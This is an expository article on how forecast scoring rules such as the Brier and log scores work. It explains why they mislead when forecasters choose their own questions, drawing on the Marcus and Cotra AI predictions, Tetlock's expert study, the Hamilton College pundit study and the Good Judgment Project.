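# Scoring public forecasters who choose their own questions

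## How forecasts are scored, and why choosing the questions matters

Forecast scoring means comparing predictions with what later happened and expressing the result as a number. Atmospheric scientists, who call it forecast verification, developed much of the method to judge statements such as "a 70% chance of rain". Researchers have since applied it to elections, wars, prices and technology, usually in tournaments where all entrants answer the same questions. A public forecaster, such as a newspaper columnist, a futurist or the head of an AI company, makes predictions in public and decides which ones to make. These people influence what others believe about the future, and scoring can help show which of them deserve that influence. But the scoring methods rest on the assumption that the people being compared faced the same questions, which is almost by definition untrue of public forecasters.

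### Two records from the same year

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), published 25 predictions for 2025 in *Review of past predictions*. He sorted them into high, medium and low confidence but gave no percentages. At the end of the year, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted sixteen of the seventeen high-confidence predictions as correct.

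Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the pace and risks of AI, also made forecasts for 2025 by answering eleven questions in a survey run by a group called Sage. Five were about AI benchmarks, four about risk categories that OpenAI uses, one about AI companies' revenue and one about public concern. Cotra later reported having been somewhat too bullish on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, forecasting about $17 billion a year when the actual figure was about $30.5 billion.

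Sixteen out of seventeen sounds like the better record. It may be, but nothing in the two records can settle the matter.

One obstacle is that Marcus stated no probabilities. "High confidence" could mean 75% or 99%, and readers interpret such phrases very differently. *How likely is "likely"?* (Collins, 2018) repeats the standard example. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, took this to mean about 65%, but members of the Board of National Estimates gave him figures from 20% to 80%. Kent later argued in *Words of Estimative Probability* for using a few odds expressions consistently. In the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, a survey of how people read these expressions, 80% of analysts came within ten points of the most common reading of "highly likely",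 but only 49% did so for "serious possibility".

Many predictions also lack resolution criteria, the written rules for what will count as yes or no, and by when. Marcus predicted that a lack of reliability would "continue to haunt" generative AI, but there is no agreed error rate for judging whether it did. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, constantly found this problem in older forecasts. One from 1983 held that "large" corporate farms under absentee owners would not account for a "significant number" of farms by 2000, and it defined neither term. Even a precise question can give a misleading result if the data behind it are wrong. Cotra suspects that Sage's revenue figure for 2024, the baseline for the forecast, was too low. If so, the miss was much smaller than it looks.

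Marcus could have fixed both problems by writing "95%" and naming a judge, but better wording would not address the choice of questions. Marcus wrote all 25 of his predictions himself, while Cotra answered the questions Sage asked. Even when every forecast is precise, two lists can differ so much in difficulty that their scores are weak evidence of who forecasts better.

### The Brier score and the log score

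The most common score goes back to Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In the form most people now use, the forecaster gives a probability *q* that something will happen, and the outcome *o* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the average of (*q* − *o*)² over all the questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

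The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a company will release a new model by June. If the company does, the Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the log score is ln 0.7 = −0.36. If June passes without a release, the Brier score is 0.7² = 0.49, and the log score is ln 0.3 = −1.20, because the forecaster gave that outcome a 30% chance.

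| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it does not | Log, if it happens | Log, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | −∞ |

Marcus's missing percentages make a large difference to his Brier score. Assuming the count of sixteen hits and one miss is correct, the same sentences and outcomes give a score of 0.114 if "high confidence" meant 70%, and half that, 0.057, if it meant 90%.

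The two scores differ most near 0% and 100%. The penalty for a single confident miss is at most 1 under the Brier score and has no limit under the log score. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, points out that the harsher penalty is sometimes appropriate, since a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome cannot keep playing. The Brier score also penalizes an error of a few points equally anywhere on the scale, while the log score penalizes it more near the ends. This matters for anyone who predicts catastrophes. Cotra put the chance of an unrecoverable loss of control over AI by the end of 2026 at 0.5%. Someone who said 5% disagrees with Cotra by a factor of ten, yet if no such loss occurs, their Brier scores on that question will differ by about 0.0025.

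Raw Brier scores can be compared directly only if they use the same scale. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for every category, counting "rain" and "no rain" separately. On a yes/no question the two errors are equal, so this doubles the score and makes the worst possible result 2 instead of 1. Brier's ten sample rain forecasts scored 0.19 on that scale, which is 0.095 on the modern one. Some later studies keep the original version. MacKay halves the sum and flips the sign, so that higher scores are better. If a study reports the score for a constant 50% forecast, that shows which scale it uses, because the forecast scores 0.25 when the scale runs to 1 and 0.5 when it runs to 2.

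### Scores that reward honesty

Brier worried about weather forecasters who wrote down whatever would score well instead of what they believed. A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters can expect no better score from any other answer than from their true belief, and strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score.

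The Brier score passes, and the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*. With probability *p* the event happens and costs (1 − *q*)². With probability 1 − *p* it does not, and costs *q*². The expected score is therefore

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster controls only *q*, which appears only in the first term. That term is a square, so its minimum is zero, which it reaches only when *q* = *p*. The log score is also strictly proper.

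Scoring people by absolute error, the plain distance between forecast and outcome, rewards them for exaggerating their confidence. Under this rule, a forecast of 70% on something that happens scores 0.3, and lower is better. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*, the expected error is *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*). This is a straight line in *q*, so its lowest point is at one end. Anyone who thinks an event more likely than not minimizes their expected error by answering 100%, and anyone who thinks it less likely does so by answering 0%. Someone who believes 70% expects to lose 0.42 by saying so and only 0.30 by saying 100%. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration raises the expected loss from 0.21 to 0.30. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% has a related defect, because 51% and 99% get the same credit.

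Specialists have trouble with this too. In early 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a test of AI forecasting called ForecastBench, introduced the Brier Index, a version of the Brier score meant to be easier to read. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, observed that few people can say what a Brier score of 0.086 means. The index takes the square root of the average Brier score, subtracts it from 1 and multiplies by 100, so perfect foresight gets 100% and a constant 50% forecast gets 50%. Superforecasters, people picked for top accuracy in earlier tournaments, had a Brier score of 0.086, which converts to 70.6%. The best AI systems at the time had 0.103, or 67.9%.

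The announcement also called the index strictly proper, on the grounds that it always rises when the Brier score falls. Two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, objected, and the authors withdrew the claim on 5 March 2026. The forecast with the best expected Brier score may not have the best expected square root of that score, because the average of square roots is generally not the square root of the average. Multiplying a score by a positive constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change which forecast is best, but taking its square root can. With a single question, the square root undoes the squaring and the index turns into absolute error, the rule that rewards bluffing.

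How much this error matters depends on the number of questions. The code that simas-fri (2026) posted for the correction calculates the best answer when every question has a true probability of 70% and the forecaster gives the same answer to all of them. With one or two questions, the best answer is 100%. With two, a forecaster who answers 100% expects an index of 61.3, while one who honestly answers 70% expects 56.4. The best answer falls to about 72% with ten questions and is close to 71% with thirty. ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions, and it takes the square root after averaging, which leaves the ranking unchanged. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which uses the index to test an AI forecasting system, also takes the root after averaging. The error therefore did little harm where it arose, but it would do more in scoring a commentator with three or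 four predictions on record.

A proper score can also stop encouraging honest forecasts when the reward isn't proportional to the score. MacKay gives the example of a football prediction contest with one prize, where players in second or third place near the end do best to exaggerate their forecasts and hope. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to shaping the answers to maximise the chance of coming first. Public forecasters mostly compete for attention, and if one spectacular hit attracts more attention than ten modest ones, they have the same incentive to exaggerate, however carefully someone scores them afterwards.

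### What a perfect forecaster scores

The proof that the Brier score is proper left a second term, *p*(1 − *p*), which the forecaster cannot influence. If *p* now stands for the true probability of the event, a forecaster who knows and reports it makes the first term zero, so the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*). This is zero only for events that are certain or impossible, and it peaks at 0.25 for an even chance.

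A perfect forecaster who answers only questions with a true probability of 5% has an expected Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. One who answers only questions with a true probability of 40% has an expected score of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, about five times worse, though neither has made a mistake. The log score has the same problem, with expected scores of −0.20 and −0.67.

The penalty for being wrong is small compared with this gap. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, shows that misjudging a probability by ten points adds 0.01 to the expected score, whereas moving from questions with a 10% chance to questions with a 20% chance adds 0.07, even if the forecaster gets both exactly right. Someone who answers 48% to every 5% question is 43 points off each time, but still has an expected score of 0.232, slightly better than a perfect forecaster's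 on 40% questions. Hoessly also ran simulations with two sets of medical risks. Perfect predictions on one set had a median score of 0.168, while predictions ten points too high had a median of 0.064 on the other set, where the outcomes were easier to foresee.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show the effect within one person's list. Cotra listed five tasks, such as organising a child's birthday party, and gave AI systems about an 80% chance of being able to do each by the end of the year. If those probabilities are right, the expected Brier score is 0.16. Cotra also gave four extreme milestones probabilities of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 0.5%. If those are right, the expected score is about 0.04. Lower scores are better, so quoting only the milestones would make Cotra look about four times as good as quoting only the tasks.

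Marcus's score of sixteen out of seventeen has the same problem, because a count of correct predictions doesn't show how likely each one was to come true. Anyone who picks seventeen statements that are each 94% likely should expect sixteen of them to come true. Marcus's predictions may or may not have been that safe, but opinion at the time was divided on at least one. Marcus contrasted his prediction that artificial general intelligence would not arrive in 2025 with Elon Musk's guess, from April 2024, that AI smarter than any single human would probably exist around the end of 2025. Someone who agreed with Musk would have called Marcus's prediction bold.

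The mix of questions also determines which skills a score can detect. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about coin flips and 50 about rare events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but answers 50% on every coin flip scores 0.125. A rival who knows only the rare events' base rate (how often such things usually happen) but has a modest edge on the coin flips wins with a lower score of about 0.10.

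If the true probabilities were known, one could subtract *p*(1 − *p*) from each score and compare what was left. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) do this in artificial worlds in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They run a computer game or an epidemic model up to some point, ask AI systems what will happen next, and then replay the same starting position, usually 1,000 times, with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event occurs is approximately its probability, and the researchers score each system only on its distance from that figure. In the city-building game, all 24 AI systems overestimated rare events. Their average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30% for events that occurred in 1.5% of replays.

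Real history runs only once, so outside a simulation people need substitutes for the true probabilities. One substitute is the forecaster's own stated probabilities. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, whose author works for the forecasting site Metaculus, computes the score that forecasters should expect if their stated probabilities were correct, and compares it with the score they got. This accounts for easy questions, but a person who answers 50% to everything expects a score of 0.25, gets 0.25 and appears flawless. Meteorologists prefer skill scores, which measure improvement over a reference forecast such as the historical frequency. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments whose events occur with different frequencies. Later methods of difficulty adjustment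 are meant to make comparisons fairer by correcting a score for how hard the answered questions were.

### Calibration without skill

A forecaster is well calibrated if things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. One can check this by grouping forecasts by stated probability and counting how many in each group came true. Cotra's forecasts for five tasks, each at 80%, are a small calibration test, and Cotra expects four of them to come true. Brier's paper includes an early example of poor calibration. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained only half the times the forecaster had put the chance between 80% and 100%.

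Unlike a raw Brier score, calibration does not automatically improve when the questions get easier, which makes it appealing for scoring people who choose their own. But forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a question about whether each one will become pope. A forecaster who answers 1% every time has perfect calibration, since one cardinal in a hundred is elected, but these forecasts don't distinguish between the cardinals. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster is better informed but has worse calibration, because one of the five front-runners wins, which is 20% where the forecast was 10%.

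The Brier score gets the order right here, at 0.0085 for the informed forecaster and 0.0099 for the other. It can do so because it combines several things, which MacKay separates with a standard formula:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

Uncertainty is *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of all questions that came out yes. Resolution measures how far the outcomes in each bin depart from that overall share, which shows whether the forecaster can tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Reliability is the calibration error. In the conclave, uncertainty is 0.0099 for both forecasters. The one who says 1% to everything has zero resolution and zero calibration error. The informed forecaster's score improves by 0.0019 from resolution and worsens by 0.0005 from calibration error.

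Forecasters can therefore be well calibrated just by quoting base rates, so a calibration chart alone can't show whether they know anything more. Gneiting and Raftery note that a weather forecast that repeats the historical record for the date is calibrated by construction but often lacks sharpness, meaning that it is seldom far from the average. Base rates are still a good place to start, and many pundits would improve by using them.

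### Who selects the predictions

Question-selection bias occurs when a track record is distorted by which predictions it includes. The forecaster, whoever records the predictions and whoever grades them can each introduce this bias.

Forecasters who choose their own questions can change their scores with a choice as small as a date. The blog post *Can you cheat the Brier score?* describes a hypothetical rival to Metaculus that wants a better score than the original. Metaculus was asking whether SpaceX would land people on Mars before 2030. If the rival asks about 2020 instead, the answer is more certain, and equally skilled forecasters will score better. This can happen without anyone intending it. A sceptic who predicts each January that some breakthrough will not arrive within twelve months is usually answering an easier question than an enthusiast who names the year in which it will arrive.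 Forecasters also choose which questions to skip, so forecasting platforms need a rule for skipped questions.

Whoever compiles a forecaster's record chooses which statements to include. Most public forecasters keep no register, so a journalist or researcher has to assemble one, usually from what people still remember or quote, and people remember a striking hit more easily than a dull miss. Paleka and colleagues find the same bias in tests of AI systems. Researchers often generate the test questions from old news reports, which cover what happened far more than what failed to happen. If a company closes in January, it drops out of the news, so the reports don't lead to questions about its third quarter that someone could reasonably have asked beforehand. When Marcus reviewed the predictions that had held up by the end of 2024, he included some from 2022, 2001 and 1998. He also listed some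 failures, such as being "flat out wrong" about investors, but he decided which old statements counted as predictions.

Grading involves choices about which predictions are clear enough to judge, which deserve partial credit and which belong in the headline figure. Marcus acknowledged that one 2024 prediction, about disillusionment with AI, was overstated and perhaps deserved partial credit. The count of sixteen out of seventeen for 2025 covers only his high-confidence predictions and leaves out the eight he had marked medium or low. Excluding those eight is reasonable because he was less sure of them, but he made that choice after seeing the results.

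The timing of grading can introduce a bias even when the grader is neutral. Among questions that had been answered by January 2024, Paleka and colleagues found one on whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. It could have been answered that early only if the answer was yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2036.

Many questions about advanced AI can be answered yes early but can be answered no only at the deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to each of ten developments by 2040, and that this is exactly right, so three of them will happen, all by the late 2020s. A grader who then scores every question with a known answer will score only those three, giving the forecaster a poor Brier score of 0.49 and a rival who said 90% to all ten a score of 0.01. In 2040, when all ten answers are known, the first forecaster scores 0.21 and the rival 0.57. Paleka and colleagues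 recommend keeping only questions for which the grader could have confirmed any of the possible answers by the time of scoring. Under that rule, none of the ten would count towards either person's record before 2040.

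## Political commentators scored by Tetlock and by Hamilton College students

Two studies of political commentators differed in who chose the questions. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, wrote the questions himself, asked experts for probabilities and published the results in the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Five students at Hamilton College in New York State collected and graded predictions that columnists, politicians and television guests had chosen to make around the 2008 US election. Tetlock's method allows fairer comparisons between people, but it can't measure the predictions that the public hears. The students' method does measure them, but it has all the problems of letting people pick their own questions.

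### Experts answering Tetlock's questions

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. By 2003 they had given him 82,361 forecasts, on their own fields and on others, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong's *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (2007). A typical question had three possible answers. Jason Collins's chapter *Expert Political judgment* gives the example of whether GDP growth will be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated each answer from 0 to 10, and ratings that add up to ten can serve as probabilities. The total of 82,361 probably counts each rating separately, because Dan Gardner and Tetlock, in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, mention only some 28,000 predictions, about a third as many.

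The best-known reference forecast in the study is a chimpanzee throwing darts, which in the long run gives each of three answers a probability of one third. On Brier's original scale, where lower is better, that forecast always scores 0.67. An expert who gives the answers 60%, 30% and 10% will score 0.54 on average if those probabilities are right, but 0.79 if the three outcomes are equally likely. Experts can therefore do worse than chance by giving different probabilities to equally likely outcomes.

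Gardner and Tetlock report that the average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. But Tschoegl and Armstrong report that when the possible outcomes were "better", "same" and "worse", the forecasters frequently did worse than if they had given each outcome a one-third probability. Specialists were at best barely more accurate than well-informed people from other fields. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins reports that formal statistical models, which forecast a quantity from its own past and from related quantities, did far better than the experts.

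Some experts were consistently better than others, and how they thought best distinguished them. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea and are confident in it, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and doubt all of them a little. Foxes forecast more accurately than hedgehogs, but still less accurately than the statistical models.

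Tetlock adjusted the scores to test several possible excuses for the hedgehogs. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, written for an investment research site, lists the results. One excuse was that hedgehogs had faced harder questions, which could have been true even in Tetlock's study because specialists in different regions answered about different countries. Adjusting for difficulty improved the scores of both hedgehogs and foxes, but the hedgehogs did not catch up. Another excuse was that hedgehogs take more risks and deserve extra credit for bold predictions that come true. No reasonable amount of extra credit made up for the bold predictions that failed.

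Forecasters had a better excuse when they said they were almost right. Suppose a forecaster gave a 90% chance that a government would fall, and it survived by a few votes. The penalty under the Brier score is 0.81. A grader who accepts that the government nearly fell might count the outcome as 0.3 instead of 0, which cuts the penalty to 0.36. For a cautious forecaster who said 40%, the penalty would fall from 0.16 to 0.01. The bold forecaster's penalty falls by 0.45 and the cautious one's by only 0.15, so credit for near misses favours people who make confident mistakes. It helped the hedgehogs in Tetlock's data, but only implausibly large credits closed the gap.

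Forecasters who get such credit for near misses should also lose credit for predictions that only just came true, but they rarely ask for that. Tetlock gave a 1998 article on these defences the subtitle "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right". The excuses also affected what people learned. LeCompte reports that after a wrong forecast, hedgehogs changed their minds by only 19% of the amount required by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, while foxes changed theirs by 59%.

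Much later, Tetlock tried a more drastic version of the near-miss test on forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, found that specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons. Rescoring the forecasts as if Iran had got the bomb before 2022 widened the specialists' lead, and rescoring them as if there had been a nuclear war eliminated it. Giving credit for near misses therefore requires judging which alternative histories were close, and that judgment can determine which group scores better.

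LeCompte reports that Tetlock found experts with more media prominence tended to be more overconfident. In a passage of his book that Stafforini reproduces online, Tetlock adds that "balanced" thinkers, who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other", were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent (0.28). He thought that causality ran both ways, since overconfident people may be more quotable and may also seek more attention. The link with prominence is modest, with thinking style accounting for roughly 8% of the variation (0.28 squared). Fame is therefore some reason to discount pundits' confidence in general, but not enough to dismiss a particular pundit.

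### Objections to the chimp comparison

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote in *Tackling Tetlock* that the project filled him with awe, but he thought it underestimated experts. He argued on Econlib (2007) that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps. Tetlock deliberately left out what he called "dumb questions", those with obvious answers, and experts do best on those. Tetlock also divided the possible answers into reasonable categories. A chimp that had to come up with its own growth forecast might say 400%, but it can't be that far off when it picks from three sensible ranges.

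This effect can be large. If experts average 0.64 on a hundred hard questions, they barely beat the chimp's 0.67. Adding a hundred easy questions, on which the experts give 98% to the correct answer and 1% to each of the others, lowers their average to 0.32, while the chimp still scores 0.67. The experts now beat chance easily, though they know no more than before. Tetlock's finding that experts barely beat chance is therefore specific to the questions he picked. His comparison of foxes with hedgehogs is less affected by the choice of questions, because both groups faced questions of the same kind.

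Caplan also pointed out that the one group of laypeople Tetlock tested, psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, did far worse than the experts and worse than the chimp. People who cite the book as proof that anyone's opinion is as good as an expert's have misread it. Tetlock and colleagues agree that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. They say the experts did better than chimps overall, but struggled to beat outsiders to their fields and had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, policy shifts and economic indicators.

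Other critics asked whether accuracy was the right thing to measure. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), a political scientist who builds forecasting models, argued that experts have an unusual store of facts, and that nobody should have expected them to also have a reliable way of turning facts into predictions. Tschoegl and Armstrong defended the hedgehogs. Tschoegl had worked in Tokyo as an economist for a Swiss bank, and his clients consulted several forecasters to get a range as well as an average. An optimistic hedgehog and a pessimistic one give them the range, and on average hedgehogs' forecasts differed little from foxes'. This seems right, and it means that a forecaster with a bad score can still be worth hearing alongside others, though it doesn't help a reader who follows only one forecaster.

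### Commentators in their own words

Hamilton students Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues, working with the public policy professor P. Gary Wyckoff, published *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* in May 2011. They listed 22 widely read newspaper columnists and 36 people who had appeared at least five times on the Sunday morning political shows of NBC, ABC and CBS. They drew 25 names at random and added the columnist George Will because of his prominence. They then looked for predictions made from September 2007 to December 2008, generally reading up to twenty columns or broadcast transcripts per person. If someone had fewer than five testable predictions, they replaced that person with another name drawn at random.

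The students found predictions by looking for predictive language. They compiled a dictionary that rated words from 1 (it will not happen) to 5 (it absolutely will), with 3 for a hedge. They threw out "if X, then Y" predictions when X did not happen. Two students coded each person separately and then agreed on a final list. For the headline score they ignored the difference between 4 and 5, or between 1 and 2, and kept only the direction:

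Prognosticator Value Score = 10 × (right − wrong) / (right + wrong + hedged).

The score runs from −10 to 10. Paul Krugman, an economist and *New York Times* columnist, scored highest, with fifteen predictions right, one wrong and one hedged, which gives 10 × (15 − 1)/17 = 8.2. Cal Thomas, a conservative columnist, scored lowest, at −8.7, with one right and fourteen wrong.

A commentator who believes that an event has probability *p* can expect *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points for predicting it, before the multiplication by ten, and 0 for hedging. Anyone who thinks an event more likely than not therefore gets the best expected score by predicting it. The score is not strictly proper, because "probably" earns exactly as much as "certainly". It is not even proper, because the hedge category penalizes some honest answers. A commentator who believes 55% and says that it could go either way gets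 0, but would expect 0.1 for announcing that it will happen. The score therefore encourages the kind of confident talk that Tetlock found among hedgehogs.

Commentators who choose their own predictions can also raise this score by making fewer of them. Krugman averaged 0.82 points per prediction, so another would have raised his expected average only if he thought it at least 91% likely to be right. The students noticed that several of the people they rated "good" had made easy predictions. David Brooks of the *New York Times* got seven of his thirteen hits from a single column on financial regulation, including the prediction that some oversight of the economy would be put in place. Maureen Dowd, also of the *Times*, got credit for saying that the US would keep many troops in Iraq for a long time. Tetlock left out "dumb questions" like these, which may have made experts look worse than they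 are. Because the students' sample included them, it probably made commentators look better than they are.

Hamilton College's *Pundits as Accurate as Coin Toss According to Study* nevertheless told the public that anyone could match most of these commentators by flipping a coin. The students' own score sheets don't support this. They add up to 229 predictions right, 130 wrong and 77 hedged, so the commentators were right 64% of the time when they didn't hedge. That is 436 predictions in total, although the study's summary gives 472.

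The students counted every hedge as a failure when they tested each person against a coin toss, which made the coin look better. Will had 18 right, 14 wrong and 16 hedges, so they scored him as 18 out of 48 and listed him as significantly worse than a coin. They also calculated the chance of getting exactly the observed number right, whereas the standard test uses the chance of a result at least that extreme. They described their version of the test as more conservative, but it gives smaller p-values and so makes significance easier to reach. Under the standard one-sided test, Will's p-value rises from 0.026 to about 0.056, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

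None of this shows that the commentators were skilled. People who can choose safe predictions can easily beat a coin flip, and an attentive newspaper reader might have matched the 64%. The students had no reference forecast to test that possibility.

### A ranking from one election year

About two thirds of the predictions concerned the election (67% for non-politicians and 64% for politicians), which Barack Obama and the Democrats won comfortably. The students found that liberals had predicted better than conservatives, and suspected that the election result was the reason. Liberals still came out ahead when the students removed predictions about the November vote. But the comparison covered only 26 people over a single sixteen-month period, with a recession and an unpopular Republican president, and the students declined to generalize beyond it.

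Repetition increased the election's influence on individual scores. Senator Lindsey Graham, a friend and adviser of the Republican candidate John McCain, repeatedly predicted, in different words, that McCain would win, and 27 of his 41 predictions were wrong. A hypothetical commentator makes twenty predictions. Thirteen say in different words that one candidate will win, and five of the other seven come true. The commentator scores 8.0 if the candidate wins, which is about Krugman's level, and −5.0 if the candidate loses, which is below Graham's −3.4. The example is extreme, since real election predictions don't all depend on the same result, but treating such statements as independent evidence greatly overstates how informative the score is.

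Even without repetition, small samples would have produced a wide spread of scores. Suppose every commentator had a 64% chance of being right on each committed prediction, independently of the others. A commentator with sixteen such predictions, as Krugman had, would get at least fifteen right only 0.8% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 26 such commentators would do so is about 18%. Krugman's place at the top is therefore weak evidence that he was better than the rest. He wrote mostly about the economy, so the election can't explain his score, but many of his predictions depended on the same housing and unemployment crisis.

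Luck of this kind can't explain Thomas's score. On the same assumptions, a forecaster would get only one of fifteen predictions right about seven times in a million. Either he was unusually bad at forecasting or his predictions depended on one another, and there are signs of the second. He expected a Republican president and thought Sarah Palin would carry the ticket to victory, so he would have ranked higher if McCain had won.

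Political leaning did not fully explain the scores. Brooks, the columnist Kathleen Parker and Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson were all on the conservative half of the students' scale and scored above 5, while Carl Levin, a Democratic senator, scored below zero. The ranking probably reflects some skill, but one election year is not enough to separate skill from partisanship and luck.

### Putting numbers on vague words

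A proper score requires probabilities. Tetlock asked for them, but the Hamilton students had to guess them from the commentators' words. Sherman Kent proposed a fixed scale for such words in 1964, after his colleagues had disagreed widely about what "serious possibility" meant. On his scale, "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take six. Analysts can agree to use such a scale, but pundits never have, so applying Kent's scale to their columns assumes that they mean what he meant.

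In later experiments, as in the CIA survey described earlier, readers gave the numbers they attach to such words. In one, whose wording appears on Decision Science News, a site about decision research, participants imagined reading in a news report that it was "doubtful" that a woman would be elected president in 2016, or "likely" that a private company would be selling trips to the moon by 2040. They used sliders to mark the lowest plausible meaning, the best one and the highest. This shows the range of meanings each reader thinks a word allows, as well as how far readers differ. A drawback of using real events is that someone who considers moon tourism absurd may read "likely" as a lower number than they would in a weather forecast.

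A forecaster who has a number in mind also loses information by using words instead. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 geopolitical forecasts from a tournament that Tetlock helped to run after the book. Rounding the forecasts to the coarser categories that common verbal expressions imply made them less accurate.

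Suppose a columnist wrote in late 2007, "Hillary Clinton will probably win the Democratic nomination." The columnist never said what "probably" meant, so the grader has to choose a number for it, and that choice affects the columnist's score.

| "Probably" means | Brier, if Clinton wins | Brier, if Clinton loses | Log, if Clinton wins | Log, if Clinton loses | Hamilton points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
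| 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.60 | −0.80 | +1 or −1 |
| 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 | −0.43 | −1.05 | +1 or −1 |
| 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 | −0.29 | −1.39 | +1 or −1 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 | +1 or −1 |

Clinton lost, so if a grader reads the columnist's phrase as 55%, the columnist scores 0.30, only a little worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. If the grader reads it as 90%, the score is 0.81, which is a serious failure. A grader who dislikes the columnist and already knows the result can pick the higher number without clearly misreading the phrase. Graders should therefore fix the number for each phrase before they look at outcomes, and preferably take it from readers who don't know who wrote the sentence.

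The same choice determines whether the Hamilton commentators as a group beat a coin. Of their 359 committed predictions, 64% were right. Ignoring hedges and assigning every prediction the same probability gives an average Brier score of 0.239 if that probability is 55% and 0.300 if it is 90%. A coin scores 0.25, and lower is better, so the group beats it only if the assigned probability is below about 78%. Most of the commentators said "will" or "won't", which sounds much more confident than that. Taken literally, their predictions score worse than a coin because they were overconfident, even though they were right more often than a coin would have been.

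Assigning the same probability to every prediction changes the gaps between people's scores but not their order, since whoever has the higher share of correct predictions still gets the better Brier score. The order can change if the grader assigns different probabilities to different words. Suppose one pundit says "will" twenty times and is right fifteen times, while another says "probably" twenty times and is right fourteen times. The students' formula puts the first ahead, 5.0 to 4.0. If "will" means 99% and "probably" means 75%, the second has the better Brier score, 0.213 to 0.245 (lower is better). If "will" means 90% instead, the first is narrowly ahead, 0.210 to 0.213.

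## Ranking people who skipped questions in the Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to run, resembled his earlier study of experts in that its organisers wrote precise questions and asked for probabilities. But each forecaster decided which questions to answer, much as the commentators in the Hamilton students' study chose what to predict. Most of the possible answers were therefore missing, and researchers have tried several ways of ranking the forecasters despite the gaps.

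### The tournament

The Good Judgment Project was one of five university-based teams in a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, and it won. IARPA, an agency that funds research for US intelligence, paid for the tournament. The project's participants needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete two hours of psychological and political tests.

Questions stayed open for weeks or months, and forecasters could change their probabilities at any time. One question asked whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January 2014. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its resolution criteria. Representatives of all six governments had to meet at the same time, at an event officially described as a resumption of the talks, and the rules fixed the deadline to the second. On 20 December 2013, one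 forecaster gave this a 2% chance, partly because so little time was left.

Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, count about 458,000 forecasts by over 4,300 people on over 300 questions in the project's first three years. The average forecaster answered 55 questions a year, and almost 66% of the possible forecaster-question pairs had no forecast.

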